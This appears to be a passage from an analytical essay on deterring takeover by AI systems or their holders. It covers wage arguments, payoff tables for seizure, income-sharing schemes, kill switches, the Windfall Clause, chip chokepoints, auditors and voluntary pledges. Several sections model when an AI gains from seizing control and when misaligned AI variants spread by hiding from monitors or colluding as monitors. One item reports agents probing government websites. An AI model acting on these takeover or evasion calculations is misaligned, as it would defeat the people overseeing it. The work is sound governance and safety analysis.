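Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the company Assadi works for, argues that a very capable AI has little need for violence because it can earn high wages and buy what it wants, even if it only wants paperclips. A takeover could fail, and a plot is more likely to leak as more allies join it. Barnett also expects people to become less of an obstacle to AIs as human influence shrinks, so AIs would have less reason to attack them.

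Lawful wealth increases the share of output an AI receives in peace, but the AI could also spend that wealth on a stronger attempt to seize control. Suppose total output is 100, 80 of it would survive a seizure, and fighting costs 5.

| AI's peaceful income | Its chance of winning | Value of an attempt | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 3 | No |
| 50 | 70% | 51 | Yes |
| 90 | 95% | 71 | No |

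With these numbers, the AI has an incentive to seize control unless it is poor or owns nearly everything. Barnett could reply that a rich AI would have rich rivals with an interest in stopping it, which would keep its chance of winning low. His argument is therefore most convincing where wealth is spread among many AIs that don't act together.

Companies may also be reluctant to build AIs that keep their own wages, so Filan said the proposal might be a pause on AI development in disguise. Assadi thinks companies would respond by building AIs that want to hand their wages over, so property rights would reward work on alignment. If alignment turned out to be hard, companies would build fewer AIs, which he regards as an advantage. As a compromise, he suggests the developer could own less than 100 per cent of the AI.

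### Payments and ownership

Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing AI income by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces the income. The last column adds what a holder would have to do to take the income back.

| Scheme | What people get | How a holder could take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | Stop giving |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | Stop the payments, or let them fall behind growth |
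| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from assets the state owns | Take control of the fund or the state |
| Universal basic capital | Shares or other assets of their own | Expropriate or dilute very many owners |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Assets that each owner can shut down or destroy | The same, after disabling the switches |

All five arrangements raise the share that people outside the holder's circle receive under peace, which gives them less reason to revolt. Yearly payments do not reduce what a winner could keep, and they can shrink as a share of output even if the holder never cancels them. If the economy grew by 30 per cent a year, a fixed payment worth 20 per cent of output would be worth only about 5 per cent after five years.

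Shares gain value as the company that issued them grows, and their owners can keep receiving dividends if the company moves abroad. To take the shares, a holder of advanced AI would have to break property law openly, which might alarm other owners. But it could instead move its best business into a new company that the public did not own.

People could buy shares with a basic income, so the case for the state handing out shares instead of cash is not obvious. Trammell and Ho's reasons for handing out shares include the risk that people given cash would save too little and the danger that very concentrated ownership poses to everyone. Selling shares to a potential holder of advanced AI makes the seller's neighbours slightly less safe, which is an argument for restricting such sales.

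Kill switches would let people shut down capital, much as workers can now withhold their labour by striking. Trammell and Ho offer them as an extreme case and warn that a badly designed scheme could be very dangerous. In an earlier example, a holder that received 50 in peace expected 67 from seizure if 90 per cent of output survived. If kill switches cut the surviving share to 50 per cent, the holder would expect only 35 from seizure.

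Switches that let owners destroy their machines would make seizure less attractive only if owners were willing to use them. After a seizure, the winner could offer a small pension to everyone who left their machines running and nothing to anyone who destroyed one. Many owners would probably take the pension. An automatic switch would avoid this problem but might destroy machines by accident.

Switches could work even if the holder needed nobody's labour, because the holder would still depend on people's consent. They become less effective as the holder builds machines without them. If machines with switches produced 40 per cent of output, and new machines without switches then doubled total output every year, the share from machines with switches would fall to 5 per cent in three years.

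### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise to give away much of any enormous profits they make in future. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of gross world product. It would owe 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world product, 20 per cent on those between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that.

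"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company that has promised to donate part of any extremely large profits. The company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.41 trillion and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of $488 billion a year. If a company in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of reaching this point and discounted the future at 10 per cent a year, the promise would have cost it about $650 million, around 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

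The promise costs the company little when it signs because it will probably never have to pay. If the windfall arrived, the company would owe $488 billion a year forever, a debt of about $4.9 trillion at the same discount rate. Breaking the promise would then save the company more than 7,000 times what the promise cost at signing. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting and monitoring could prevent some evasion, but they concede that the clause probably can't stop a company from deliberately breaking it.

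Like a heavy tax, the clause could make seizure more attractive to a company with very high profits. A company whose profits were 50 per cent of world product would owe nearly 22 per cent of world product and keep about 28 per cent. If seizing control were worth 35 per cent, the company would gain from it under the clause, but not without the clause, when it would keep the full 50 per cent. One reply is that no public would let a company keep half of world output, so it would face heavy taxes or expropriation even without the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes may be better overall, but prefer to start with the clause because it needs only a company's agreement and can share money across borders.

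OpenAI once made a similar promise. In 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and said anything above the cap would go to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit received about 26 per cent of the shares. The public's indirect claim thus changed from a promised payment into ownership, but it became smaller if profits far exceed the cap.

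### Sharing between countries

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They contrast the Chamberlen family of London, who kept obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations to protect their business, with Volvo, which let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt without paying. They mention releasing models, free access and public services as ways to share AI, but do not set out a detailed plan.

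Sharing AI technology could also keep the peace between states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals to offer the technology to countries that join a safety treaty. Members would restrict trade in AI products with countries that do not join. This increases what members gain without fighting and makes leaving the treaty more expensive. The arrangement works while the leading country wants members' markets or their restraint. If the leading country later needs neither, it may stop sharing.

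Some benefits are harder to take back than others. A country that only has remote access to a model can lose it overnight, but nobody can recall a published model or chips already in another country's data centres. The benefits that are hardest to withdraw are often those that add most to the recipient's military strength, so a leader that wants to share generously may still hesitate to provide them.

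### Joint control of chokepoints

Mohseni notes that proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres would preserve leverage over AI only for whoever controls the supply. If a few governments controlled it jointly, they could bargain with an AI or its owner. Whether anyone else benefited would depend on how those governments treated them. Even citizens of the member states would have this leverage only through their government, which might be the AI holder they needed protection from.

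A voting rule determines how easily members can block supplies and how easily an attacker can obtain them. Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of capturing or coercing each controller, each controller approves a legitimate request 90 per cent of the time, and these chances are independent.

| Who must approve a supply | Chance an attacker gets it by force | Chance a legitimate request succeeds |
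|---|---|---|
| One controller | 30% | 90% |
| Any three of five | 16% | 99% |
| All five | 0.2% | 59% |

Requiring unanimity protects best against force, but it lets any member withhold agreement until the others meet its demands. Requiring three of five members to agree protects against both problems better than having a single controller. Real alliances would be less secure than those in the table, because an attacker that defeated one member might frighten others into giving in, and a powerful member might already control several votes.

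Joint control lowers an attacker's chance of winning. If the machines need continued supplies, it also lowers the output the attacker could keep. But a joint office that decided who in the world could buy advanced chips could itself become a target, worth capturing by bribery, a coup or invasion. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes plans for a joint international AI laboratory, which might end a race but would also put much of the world's best AI in one place. Spreading the laboratory's equipment across several countries could reduce that concentration, but would make it somewhat less efficient.

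The veto also needs rules about when members will not use it. A buyer that expects an embargo whatever it does has reason to attack early, as Japan did in 1941. A guarantee of supply to everyone who follows the rules would reduce that danger, if buyers believed the guarantee. But a chokepoint stops working once a holder can make the input itself, and a guarantee may only slow the holder's efforts to do so. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI still depends on people, as well as how capable it is.

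### Evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluators deter seizure mainly by making a secret attempt more likely to fail. In the earlier coup example, a plotter with every advantage AI could offer had an 80 per cent chance of success, and the attempt was worth 51.6 to him, compared with 5 for staying at peace. If evaluators had a 60 per cent chance of discovering and stopping the attempt, his chance of success would fall to 32 per cent and the attempt would be worth about 7.4, still more than peace. At a 70 per cent chance of discovery, it would be worth almost nothing, so he would stay at peace.

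This depends on somebody acting on what the evaluators find. The evaluators may also see little of what a government does with a model after a company delivers it.

If AIs do the monitoring, they need monitoring too. In Mohseni's model, AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave people a share x of their resources and misaligned ones leave nothing, so the misaligned ones spread faster unless someone penalises them. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

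σq < x

Suppose x is 0.2, q is 0.5 and σ is 0.6. The expected penalty, qσ, is 0.3, which is greater than x, so misaligned variants die out. If AIs became better at hiding and q fell to 0.3, the expected penalty would be 0.18, which is less than x, and misaligned variants would spread.

If the monitors come from the same population of AIs that they watch, the misaligned ones catch nobody. Misaligned variants then take over once they make up more than 1 − x/(σq) of the population, where q is what aligned monitors would catch. In this example, that threshold is a third. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

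### What companies and governments had promised by late 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 to put third-party evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Both companies' promises were voluntary.

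On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Its reported terms concern how the companies behave, so the accord does little about a president who might misuse their systems.

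Companies have withdrawn voluntary promises before. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The usual defence of dropping such a promise is that a company that pauses alone lets less careful rivals get ahead. This argument is reasonable, but it also means that competition can lead a company to drop a promise just when keeping it starts to hurt its business.

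Voluntary restraint still has some effect. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after its agents had probed government websites, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The accord might also help if auditors' findings reach investors, courts or voters who can punish a company. Neither voluntary restraint nor the accord would deter a holder that expected to escape punishment by all three.

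Some commitments have legal force. New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Courts can fine a company that violates the Act, but the threat of a fine deters only a company that expects to remain subject to the courts.

Developers could also build a promise into the AI itself. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to follow a published set of rules called the Model Spec. A commenter on the 2026 blog post *on owning galaxies* argues that a chief executive could hardly rewrite such rules to serve himself, because staff, shareholders and the government would object. Another replies that he could do it through small changes that each looked harmless. Training also does not guarantee that a model will follow its rules in situations very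 unlike those in its training.

Mohseni argues that laws meant to protect people after they have lost their leverage work only if another AI enforces them or the AI they bind has goals that lead it to obey. If another AI enforces them, people depend on that AI's goals. An early promise is therefore more useful if it leaves people able to punish a breach later, or if they use the time it gives them to learn how to build AIs that keep it.

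### Treaties

States could promise restraint to one another, but *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) identifies weak implementation and accountability as a gap. It suggests compliance reviews modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Trade Organization.

Both models rely mostly on information. The trade body's policy reviews are explicitly not a basis for enforcing its members' obligations. The IAEA can inspect nuclear sites and report violations to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. In 1993 the agency reported that North Korea was breaking its commitments. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

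Inspection can still prevent a fight that starts from a mistaken fear. In the earlier example, the declining state could not tell whether its rival's chance of winning would rise to 0.6 or 0.9. It would hold back if an inspector showed that the figure was 0.6. If the figure were 0.9, inspection would confirm the danger, and the declining state would need a penalty that its rival would still fear the following year.
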